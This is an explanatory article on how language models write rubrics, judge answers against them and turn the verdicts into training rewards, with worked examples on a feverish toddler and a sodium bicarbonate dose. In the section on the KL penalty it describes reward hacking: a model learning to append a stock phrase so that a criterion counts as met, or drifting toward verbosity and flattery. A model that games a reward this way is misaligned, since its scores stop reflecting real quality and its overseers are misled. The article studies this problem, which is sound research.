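# Model-generated rubrics as training rewards for language models

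## Training language models without a checkable answer

In language model training, a rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt, usually with a weight on each criterion. Since about 2025, AI developers have used rubrics to train models on tasks such as medical advice or essay writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. One language model writes the criteria, a second decides which of them an answer meets, and the resulting score is used as the reward for training a third.

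Reinforcement learning, one of the methods that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, requires a score for each answer. In supervised fine-tuning, an earlier step, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, something outside the model gives each a numerical score (the reward), and an update makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Rewards also have to be inexpensive to produce because training uses so many. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 answers per prompt in training, so one pass over the set requires about 320,000 rewards.

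For arithmetic, a few lines of code can give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. For programming, the developer runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Kimi, the team behind the K2 model at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives maths and competition coding as typical verifiable tasks, and a research report as one that people usually regard as non-verifiable. Medical advice is also hard to verify. If a parent writes that a two-year-old has a fever of 39.5 °C and asks what to give, two good answers may share hardly a sentence, and a bad one may differ from a good one only in the dose. A trusted reference answer helps, but only if a judge can read it and compare it with the model's answer.

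### Signals that people make

The established solution is to ask people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the second. The raw material is the preference label, a human verdict on which of two answers is better. A label covers only the pair that the person read. The reward model, a network that reads any answer and outputs one number, extends those verdicts to new answers. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the numbers r for answers A and B fix the probability that a person prefers A:

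P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal numbers give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

The labels are expensive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that training typically requires tens of thousands of them, and a developer who changes the objective has to collect new ones. Nobody can read that many labels and summarise what they jointly reward. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to rely on superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. A reward model also learns the habits of the people who supplied the labels. Bai and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, report that their own earlier assistant was evasive and often refused to discuss controversial questions. They traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded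 evasive replies to harmful requests.

Constitutional AI kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with about ten principles written in plain language. In the first phase, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second phase, a model used a principle to choose the better of two answers. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, and it supplied the reward.

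Ten sentences take very little work to produce compared with tens of thousands of labels, and anyone can read them. But Bai and colleagues conceded that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. For open-ended tasks, a principle that applies to every prompt is also too general to set specific requirements, such as that advice about a feverish toddler base the medicine dose on body weight.

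Experts can write that requirement for each prompt. The largest well-known case is HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues. That is nearly ten per dialogue and about 185 per physician. With as many criteria per prompt, a training set of 20,000 prompts would need about 194,000, all written by people whose time is scarce. Chen and colleagues call the cost prohibitive and consider it the direct motive for automation. Expert criteria also cover only the prompts that experts have seen, so experts must write more for each new subject.

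### Three roles for models

The substitute is a list in the same form as the expert's, but written by a model. This *rubric writer*, usually a strong general-purpose model, receives a prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes the criteria. A *judge* receives the prompt, an answer and the criteria, and decides which criteria the answer meets. A formula or the judge itself then combines the verdicts into one number. The *target model*, which is being trained, produces the answers and is updated using these numbers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, formally define the roles as separate, although a single model can fill more than one.

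Separating the rubric writer, the judge and the target model matters because each can fail in a different way. For the fever question, a rubric writer might list five criteria of equal weight: the answer bases the dose on body weight, warns against aspirin, advises fluids, names the signs that call for urgent care, and uses plain language. None of these covers whether the stated dose is correct, so an answer with a tenfold overdose could earn full marks even from a flawless judge. With a better list, a careless judge might still credit an aspirin warning that the answer never gives. Even if the rubric and the judging are both sound, the target model may fail to learn because none of the answers it tries is better than the rest.

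A rubric reward differs from a unit test. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for rubric-based grading, describes such rewards in a footnote as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A person can read why an answer scored 0.6 but can't prove that it deserved that score.

### From a score to a changed model

Most of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well the target model will do on a prompt, and reward it for beating the prediction. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the target model. GRPO does without it. The target model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. In the standard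 form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out for right-or-wrong rewards, each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much the model can gain from any single update. Suppose the target model writes four answers to the fever question, and they meet four, three, two and one of the five criteria. The last column shows what happens if the judge wrongly credits answer C with one more criterion.

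| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Advantage | Advantage after one false credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.15 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.23 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | +0.23 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.61 |

One mistaken tick makes training encourage C instead of discouraging it. If the judge had instead raised all four scores by 0.2, the advantages would not have changed, because the subtraction removes any amount that the whole group shares. So inflated scores do no harm if the judge inflates every score in the group by the same amount.

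*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all or none of a group's answers solve a problem, subtracting the group's average score makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Rubric scores can take more values than right-or-wrong scores, so exact ties should be rarer, but the advantages are still zero when every answer meets all of a rubric's criteria.

A second term in the objective restrains the whole process. The KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it compares the target model's probabilities for its own text with those of a reference model, commonly the model as it stood before this training. Training then maximises

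average score − β × divergence

where the developer chooses β. With β at 0.05, a model that has drifted by 4 units must earn 0.2 more in average score to break even, which in the fever example is one criterion out of five. The penalty limits how far the model goes. It cannot tell a useful change from a harmful one and charges the same for both.

That limit matters because the score is only a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving the answers, or while making them worse. A target model might learn that the phrase "see a doctor if you are worried" satisfies the criterion on urgent care, and append it to every answer without ever naming a warning sign. This requires no intent to deceive, because the update strengthens whatever scored above the group's average. Lambert calls the typical pattern over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising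 while quality, as measured by separate tests or by people, eventually falls. Verbosity and flattery are familiar symptoms. Preference-based reward models have the same problem, but with rubrics a person can inspect the criteria the model is exploiting.

### How rubrics became rewards

Chen and colleagues divide the history of rubrics into five overlapping phases. Up to 2023, explicit criteria began to replace overall impressions, mainly in evaluation. They then became guides for aligning models with human expectations (2023–2024), developed alongside models that reason at length (2024–2025) and served as reward signals (2025–2026). In the phase that begins in 2026, models generate and revise their own criteria. These phases don't fit every case. Constitutional AI dates from the first phase, but its principles were already used to produce a training reward.

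Shan and Shao order the same material by how much the criteria depend on the prompt. A constitution, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, is at one end, and a rubric written for that prompt alone is at the other. Work such as rule-based rewards (2024), which built safety rewards from short written rules, falls in between. They describe this ordering in Bayesian terms, with the constitution as a prior distribution over criteria and the rubric as a draw from the distribution conditional on the prompt. Much of this is notation, since many of the systems they cover write one list and compute no distribution. But it offers a useful way to understand reward hacking, as the target model overfitting to one of many reasonable lists.

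Several model reports from 2025 and 2026 describe rewards of this kind, though some don't make clear who writes the criteria. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 compares its own answers in pairs against three sets of criteria: core rubrics that express the assistant's values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The team continually updates the judge on tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgments reliable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. DeepSeek curated rubric-guided training data, used GRPO, and trained the target model to act as its own judge with only a small set of human annotations. The report doesn't make clear whether people or models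 write the rubrics.

In both systems, the judge and the target model are the same network, so the judge is likely to share the target model's blind spots. Both companies also made many other changes at the same time, so the quality of the finished models is weak evidence of how well the rubrics work.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research model that searches for sources and writes long, cited answers. Each question has its own weighted criteria, and the reward is based on a judge model's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each one. Rubicon-Preview, another research model, has public weights and was trained with a large set of reusable rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that it did better than its starting model on several tests of open-ended writing but worse on two tests of following exact instructions.

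### Agreement and improvement

Researchers evaluate such rewards by whether the rubric agrees with people and whether training on it produces answers that people prefer, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. They usually measure agreement by preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the rubric scores the human-preferred answer higher. These pairs are fixed and do not depend on the model being trained. During training, however, the model generates new answers and keeps moving towards whatever scores well. A rubric that ranks nine pairs in ten correctly may still steer training towards poor answers if the model can easily produce many answers of the kind the rubric misjudges.

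*Autorubric* includes a small training run on 402 prompts, with expert-curated criteria and a four-billion-parameter target model. The mean rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, which the researchers chose using those same 81 prompts. The run shows that the target model can learn to score higher on criteria it has not trained on, but it does not show whether readers would prefer the new answers.

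Bai and colleagues tested their written principles in two ways. On 438 pairs of answers, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as good at picking the better answer as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers also preferred the assistant trained with the principles to those that had learned harmlessness from human labels. The second result should be discounted somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who provided the labels for the rival assistants had rewarded evasion.

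## How a model writes a rubric for a prompt

Methods of generating rubrics differ mainly in what the model reads before writing one. Some provide only the user's prompt, while others add a trusted answer, a few weak answers, or two answers that somebody has already ranked. This additional material takes money or labour to obtain, so its practical value depends on how much it improves the criteria.

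### The prompt alone

The method that uses the least compute is to give a model the prompt and ask it, in a single request, to list what a good answer must do. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this direct generation. For the fever question, the model would read one sentence about a two-year-old with a temperature of 39.5 °C and might return "recommends a suitable medicine", "takes the child's age into account" and "is easy to follow".

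Direct generation suits prompts that state their own requirements. If a user wants a character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs, the writer can turn the limit into a criterion without knowing anything else. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that the checklist may only repeat the instruction in pieces. The fever question contains no dose or warning signs, so the writer must supply them from its own knowledge or leave them out. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the typical fault "rubric drift", in which the criteria become generic, invented or unconnected with the answers models give. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) adds that some generated criteria even favour the worse answer.

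Better instructions can improve the form of the criteria, but they can't supply facts the criteria depend on, such as the right dose of a drug. Li and colleagues give the model that writes the rubric thirteen rules, including that a rubric should have 3 to 25 criteria, that no two should overlap, and that each should test one thing that a judge can verify from the answer. The style guide that Tkachenko and colleagues use is similar, and also bars any criterion that makes sense only alongside another. Testing one thing at a time matters because the judge gives a single verdict per criterion. If a criterion requires both the right dose and a warning about aspirin, an answer with the right dose and no warning scores the same as an answer with neither.

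### Adding a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues require a rubric to rest on expert knowledge, cover several dimensions of quality including common errors, mark some criteria as more important than others, and consist of items that a judge can check without outside information. To get expert knowledge cheaply, they show the model writing the rubric a reference answer alongside each question.

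In one method, the model is instructed to write 7 to 20 rubric items, depending on how complex the question is. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and belongs to one of four tiers.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Weight requested | Share of criteria in the medical set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks; without them the answer is invalid | 5 | 30.7% |
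| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | Mistakes and omissions that are common for this question | −1 or −2 | 13.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 20,166 medical questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them for 20,625 science questions. The rubrics in both sets average 7.5 criteria, just above the minimum.

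One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends giving about 150 at first because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric writer turned this into seven criteria. The two Essential ones are applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. The second is far more specific than anything in the question. The fever rubric had no criterion like it, so a tenfold overdose could earn full marks. But the criterion also ties the reward to a single reference answer. If 150 is a poor recommendation, training will still teach it, and an answer that justifies a different safe dose will lose an Essential point.

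A short reference answer gives the model much less to base a rubric on. For a science question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, the reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol. The rubric again has seven items, so most of them had to come from elsewhere. One item rewards explaining "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

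Even an expert's answer may not be ideal. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers did not score well on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics, so they showed these answers to their rubric writer only as examples. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions similarly tell the rubric writer that the reference answer is not necessarily exhaustive.

Reference answers still helped in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 35.9% when the rubrics used in training were based on reference answers and 32.0% when they were written without them.

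The Pitfall tier worked less well. In a separate comparison, models trained with and without the pitfall criteria both scored 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that good pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to predict which mistakes the target model will make. Pitfalls can also be worded inconsistently. The writer is instructed to begin them with phrases such as "Does not mention", so that each describes a fault and fits a negative weight. The bicarbonate rubric follows this pattern, with a pitfall for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric instead describes a good answer, by listing what it "must not" assume, yet it also has a weight of −1. In one version of their training, Gunjal and colleagues gave every pitfall a positive weight because they took the items to describe good behaviour. Under that rule, a judge who read the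 bicarbonate pitfall literally would reward an answer for omitting the warning.

### Turning failures into criteria

Viswanathan and colleagues avoid guesswork by collecting sample answers before writing the rubric. They count an aspect of an instruction as a requirement if an answer that lacks it fails. Four small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, produce answers of varying quality to the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family then uses the instruction and these answers to write a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

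The items are yes/no questions. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). The checklist for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at fire incidents has five items. Two concern dyspraxia, but the other three ask whether the text flows logically, avoids irrelevant information and is concise, which would fit almost any question. So showing the model candidate answers doesn't fully prevent the generic criteria it writes from the prompt alone.

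In early training runs, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, and the checklists rewarded this. The researchers therefore added one universal criterion to every list, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. This criterion is a return to the fixed, constitution-like principle, used here to catch failures that a prompt-specific list misses.

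To test whether the candidate answers improved the checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists with and without the answers for InFoBench, a test of instruction following. They rated the lists for 50 easy instructions by hand, without knowing which method had produced each list, and had GPT-4o rate the lists for all 500 instructions.

| Checklists and rater | Naturalness (follows from the instruction) | Objectiveness | Comprehensiveness | Atomicity (one thing per item) | Preferred overall |
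|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, rated by hand | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Candidate-based, rated by hand | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| Direct, rated by GPT-4o | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Candidate-based lists scored higher overall in both evaluations. The results differed on comprehensiveness, which should improve when the writer sees more failures. Human raters put the candidate-based lists 8 points ahead, while GPT-4o put them 4.4 points behind, yet the paper describes the trends as consistent. With 50 checklists, an 8-point gap amounts to only four lists. The human raters' 22-point gap in atomicity is more convincing, but GPT-4o found almost no difference there. Candidate-based lists are probably somewhat better, but the ratings don't establish why.

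In a more useful comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of checklist using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On IFEval, which tests exact formatting instructions, the model started at 77.3. Candidate-based checklists raised its score to 78.6, and direct ones lowered it to 76.9. On InFoBench, both raised the score by about 6 points, from 78.1 to 84.1 and 84.3. On FollowBench, which combines several constraints in one prompt, the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with candidate-based checklists and to 72.8% with direct ones. The researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise, so the evidence for candidate-based checklists comes mostly from FollowBench. They suggest that the model had already learned in earlier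 training to do what a prompt plainly asks, so a checklist drawn from the prompt alone added little.

The method can only reveal failures that the candidates show. Here the strongest candidate was about as capable as the target model, so the failures were relevant. For a much stronger target model, the mistakes of a half-billion-parameter model would yield criteria that every answer passes, which provide no training signal.

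### Contrasting a better and a worse answer

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model a prompt and two or more ranked answers, and ask it for criteria that explain why some answers ranked above others. The criteria are either "hard rules", which are explicit requirements in the prompt, or "principles", which are broader qualities such as sound reasoning or a consistent style. For a prompt that asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the rubric has three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, including original expression and no unnecessary elaboration.

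An explanation written after the fact can be wrong, so Liu and colleagues filter the results. The model that wrote the rubric judges each pair of answers again, this time using the rubric. If at least half of these verdicts match the original ranking, they keep the rubric in the dataset, along with only the pairs it judged correctly. Four ranked answers make six pairs, so a rubric with three correct verdicts passes, and they keep those three pairs.

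Keeping a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer removes rubrics that favor the wrong answer, but it is a weak test of rubric quality. Many prompts have only one pair of answers, so a judge that guessed at random would pass half of all useless rubrics. A judge that could already tell which answer was better would pass any rubric that did not mislead it. To show that the criteria made a difference, the filter would need to compare the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric. Basing a rubric on the contrast between two answers can also produce false criteria. If the preferred answer is longer, length helps to explain the ranking, and the model writing the rubric may treat it as a sign of quality in general.

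*CDRRM* (2026) adds a step before the comparison by building a structured profile of each answer. It then asks a model for a short rubric that explains the difference between the profiles, and discards any rubric that doesn't lead the model back to the original preference.

Both projects use the surviving rubrics to train a dedicated rubric writer. Liu and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model to write the rubric from the prompt alone, so after training it needs no ranked answers. Across their tests of preference accuracy, the untrained model averaged 57.7% as both writer and judge, while the trained writer and judge averaged 70.1%. The researchers also trained the judge, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from better rubrics.

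### Combining several inputs at scale

Li and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a pipeline that starts with broad criteria and then makes them stricter. In the first stage, the writer receives the prompt, the thirteen rules and an answer it is told to treat as authoritative. In the second stage, several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, write their own lists, which a model merges in a separate request. It combines two items only if they mean exactly the same thing, and keeps the higher weight. In the third stage, a model reads two of the best answers and adds stricter criteria. For example, "is the code correct?" might become a requirement that the code handle a particular edge case efficiently.

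The resulting dataset covers about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each, about four times as many as prompts in Gunjal and colleagues' sets. Even a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model averages only about 0.6 on these rubrics, which leaves room to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

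Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the medical prompts with successive versions of the rubrics to measure what each stage contributes. LLMEval-Med is a clinical test that physicians validated.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One request to GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + rules and an answer to the prompt | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merged lists from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
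| + stricter criteria from two strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helps on both tests. The second row changes both the rules and the answer, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and trained on both versions. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 with the old rubrics to 62.1 with the new ones, but most of the gain may come from using stronger models to write the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the old rubrics, and much newer models wrote the new ones. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single request led to a score of 60.9, though on a different set of prompts.

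Long lists can reward the same point twice, because the merging rule keeps both items unless they are identical. In a sample rubric about a patient whose foot turns red when lowered after ankle surgery, one criterion gives 10 points for naming gravity-dependent blood flow as a likely cause, and another gives 8 for describing how gravity makes blood pool in a lowered foot. An answer that explains this once can earn both rewards. Long lists also require more judging. With 30 criteria and eight sampled answers, a single prompt needs up to 240 verdicts each time training reaches it.

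Tkachenko and colleagues also start with several drafts, but they use measured pass rates to decide which criteria to keep. Before writing anything, they collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. The writer sees the prompt and the strong answers, and produces five draft rubrics. A judge then checks every answer against every criterion three times, which gives each criterion an "edge":

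edge = pass rate of the strong answers − pass rate of the weak answers

Suppose strong answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 checks and weak answers pass it in all 9. The criterion's edge, which is the strong answers' pass rate minus the weak answers' pass rate, is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. This suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The pipeline picks the draft rubric with the highest average edge, adds criteria for whatever that draft missed, and removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

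They measured progress by comparing the resulting rubrics with expert-written ones. Both rubrics rank the same eight answers, and the score is the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A single draft averaged 0.359. Picking the best of five raised this only to 0.364, and borrowing missing criteria from the other four did not help. The biggest gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came when the model wrote deliberately bad answers, a separate reviewer listed their defects, and the writer turned the defects that the rubric had missed into new criteria. Pruning the list from 31 items to about 27 raised the average from 0.395 to 0.408. For this writer, concrete failures improved the rubric more than extra drafts did, which supports the reasoning behind candidate-based checklists.

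### Training the writer on preference labels

Liu and colleagues train their rubric writer to imitate rubrics that passed a filter. Reinforcement learning can use the preference labels more directly, by rewarding the writer whenever its rubric leads to the same verdict people gave. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer this way for long research reports. The reward combines agreement with human preferences between reports, a valid format, and another model's assessment of the rubric. Across 5,651 queries, the writer produces an average of 13.3 criteria per query, and 21.9% of the criteria have negative weights for specific errors or omissions.

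Rubric-ARM, a 2026 system from much of the OpenRubrics team, trains the judge as well as the rubric writer. It alternates between them, keeping one fixed while it trains the other on whether the final verdict matches the preference label. If both changed at once, a wrong verdict could come from a bad rubric or from a recent change in the judge, and the training signal would be noisier.

*C2* (2026) trains the rubric writer on pairs of rubrics, one helpful and one misleading, and trains the judge to tell them apart. The trained writer can still produce a bad rubric, so when the judge labels a new one misleading, the system compares the answers without it.

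All three systems are limited by their use of preference labels. A label records which answer won but not why, so the writer gets the same reward for a criterion that captures the real reason as for one that only correlates with it, such as length.

### How much human data remains

Many of these methods are presented as avoiding human annotation, but they do so to different degrees. Viswanathan and colleagues come closest. People wrote the WildChat instructions they used, but nobody ranked answers or wrote criteria. Methods that use reference answers still depend on human work when experts wrote those answers, as with HealthBench. Lv and colleagues rely on preference labels, which generated rubrics are supposed to replace.

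Many of the preferences in Liu and colleagues' dataset come from AI models, although they describe the filter as a check against human labels. For the science and medical prompts, two reward models chose the best and worst answers, though reward models are usually trained on human labels themselves. Another large source, UltraFeedback, consists of scores from AI models. For one set of instruction-following prompts, programs checked which answers met the constraints.

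Tkachenko and colleagues compared several methods on four sets of tasks with expert-written rubrics, which gives some idea of how much the extra material helps. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the expert rubrics.

| Method | Writer | What the writer sees | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Trained, 8 billion parameters | Prompt | 0.17 |
| Lv and colleagues | Trained, 30 billion parameters | Prompt | 0.25 |
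| Lv and colleagues, with added material | Same | Prompt, example answers, any expert material | 0.30 |
| An agent free to choose its own procedure | GPT-5.1 | Same material | 0.32 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Same material | 0.43 |

The top and bottom of the table differ in both the writer model and its input, so comparing them shows little about the effect of training a writer. The two rows for Lv and colleagues' writer are a cleaner comparison, because only the input changes. The extra material raised the correlation by 0.13 on finance and law tasks, where it included an expert's step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.11 on HealthBench, where it included a human-written answer. On the other two sets, the extra material was only example answers from models, and the correlation rose by 0.08 on consumer tasks and fell by 0.09 on professional tasks. The professional set has just 28 tasks,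 and Lv and colleagues had trained their writer on prompts alone, for research reports. Still, the larger gains came where an expert had contributed something, including in tests of a pipeline that its makers present as needing no human labels.

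## How judged criteria become a reward

GRPO compares answers by a single score, so the judge's verdicts on separate criteria have to become one number. The usual method is to add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. For a rubric of k criteria,

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria doesn't pay more than one with seven.

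This division has no effect within a GRPO group, because all the answers to a prompt share one denominator, which cancels when the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation. The scale matters when developers combine the rubric score with something else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how rubric rewards go wrong, describes training runs in which answers longer than 4,096 tokens (word fragments) lost up to 0.5. That deduction is severe when the maximum rubric score is 1, but would be trivial if it were 20.

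Criteria that describe mistakes need separate treatment. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) gives them negative weights, so an answer that makes the mistake loses points. If the denominator included those weights, a flawless answer could score above 1, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides by the positive weights alone. It also raises any negative result to 0, which means that two answers that fall below zero will tie, even if one is far more dangerous. Gunjal and colleagues give pitfalls positive weights, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake, so pitfalls never push a score below zero.

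### The bicarbonate question, scored

For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the rubric writer's weights with a fixed value for each tier: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question has two Essential items, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, so the weights total 2.0 + 2.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3.

The question was how much to give the patient in the first four hours. Suppose a detailed answer calculates the total need of 780 milliequivalents, explains the reasoning and warns about overcorrection, but never recommends the safe first dose of about 150. It misses one Essential item and scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A terse answer applies the formula, recommends about 150 and adds the warning. It scores only 2.9/5.3 = 0.55, although it is the one that gives the safe dose.

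The table puts both answers in a GRPO group with two weaker ones, neither of which recommends the safe dose.

| Answer | Recommends the safe dose | Weight earned | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, everything except the dose | No | 4.3 | 0.81 | +1.34 |
| Formula, two Important items, warning | No | 3.3 | 0.62 | +0.27 |
| Terse, both Essential items, warning | Yes | 2.9 | 0.55 | −0.16 |
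| Formula, one Important item | No | 1.7 | 0.32 | −1.45 |

Training would make the only answer with the right dose slightly less likely, and two answers without it more likely. This results from the weights, not from an error by the judge. One Important item and one Optional item together count exactly as much as one Essential item. For the terse answer to score higher than the detailed one, an Essential item would have to weigh more than 2.4. The rubric writer's original weights wouldn't fix this, because an Essential item counted for 5 and three Important items together for at least 9.

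A gate is one way to stop this trade. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images. They set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more. In the bicarbonate group, the terse answer would keep its 0.55 and the rest would get nothing, giving advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. But a gate makes ties more common. If no answer in the group recommends the safe dose, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A gate also increases the harm from a faulty Essential item, since an answer that justified a different safe dose would lose its whole score instead of a fifth of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a less drastic option, which is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all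 of them.

### One rating for the whole rubric

In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria itself. It reads the prompt, the answer and the full rubric, including the importance of each item, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge can give a bicarbonate answer without a safe dose a 3, however good the rest is. It might also mark down a dangerous statement that no criterion mentions. However, the single rating doesn't show how much the missing dose lowered it.

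Three projects have trained models both ways. The figures for Gunjal and colleagues come from an earlier version of their paper. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER.

| Project | Test | Weighted sum | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini rubrics | 1,000 HealthBench prompts | 25.6 | 31.1 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o rubrics | 1,000 HealthBench prompts | 29.8 | 31.9 |
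| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | HealthBench, criteria specific to each prompt | 32.1 | 34.9 |
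| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | HealthBench, physician criteria kept out of training | 26.0 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum beats the single rating only in the unadjusted KMed results. There, the model trained on the sum wrote final answers about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, against 72.9% for the model trained on a single rating. The KMed team suggests that a judge giving one rating stops raising it once further points no longer change its overall impression, whereas a sum rises with each additional item the answer covers. The fall to 3.8 depends on how heavily the adjustment penalises length, so it isn't a reliable measure of how bad the answers were. Still, the team chose the single rating for its final model.

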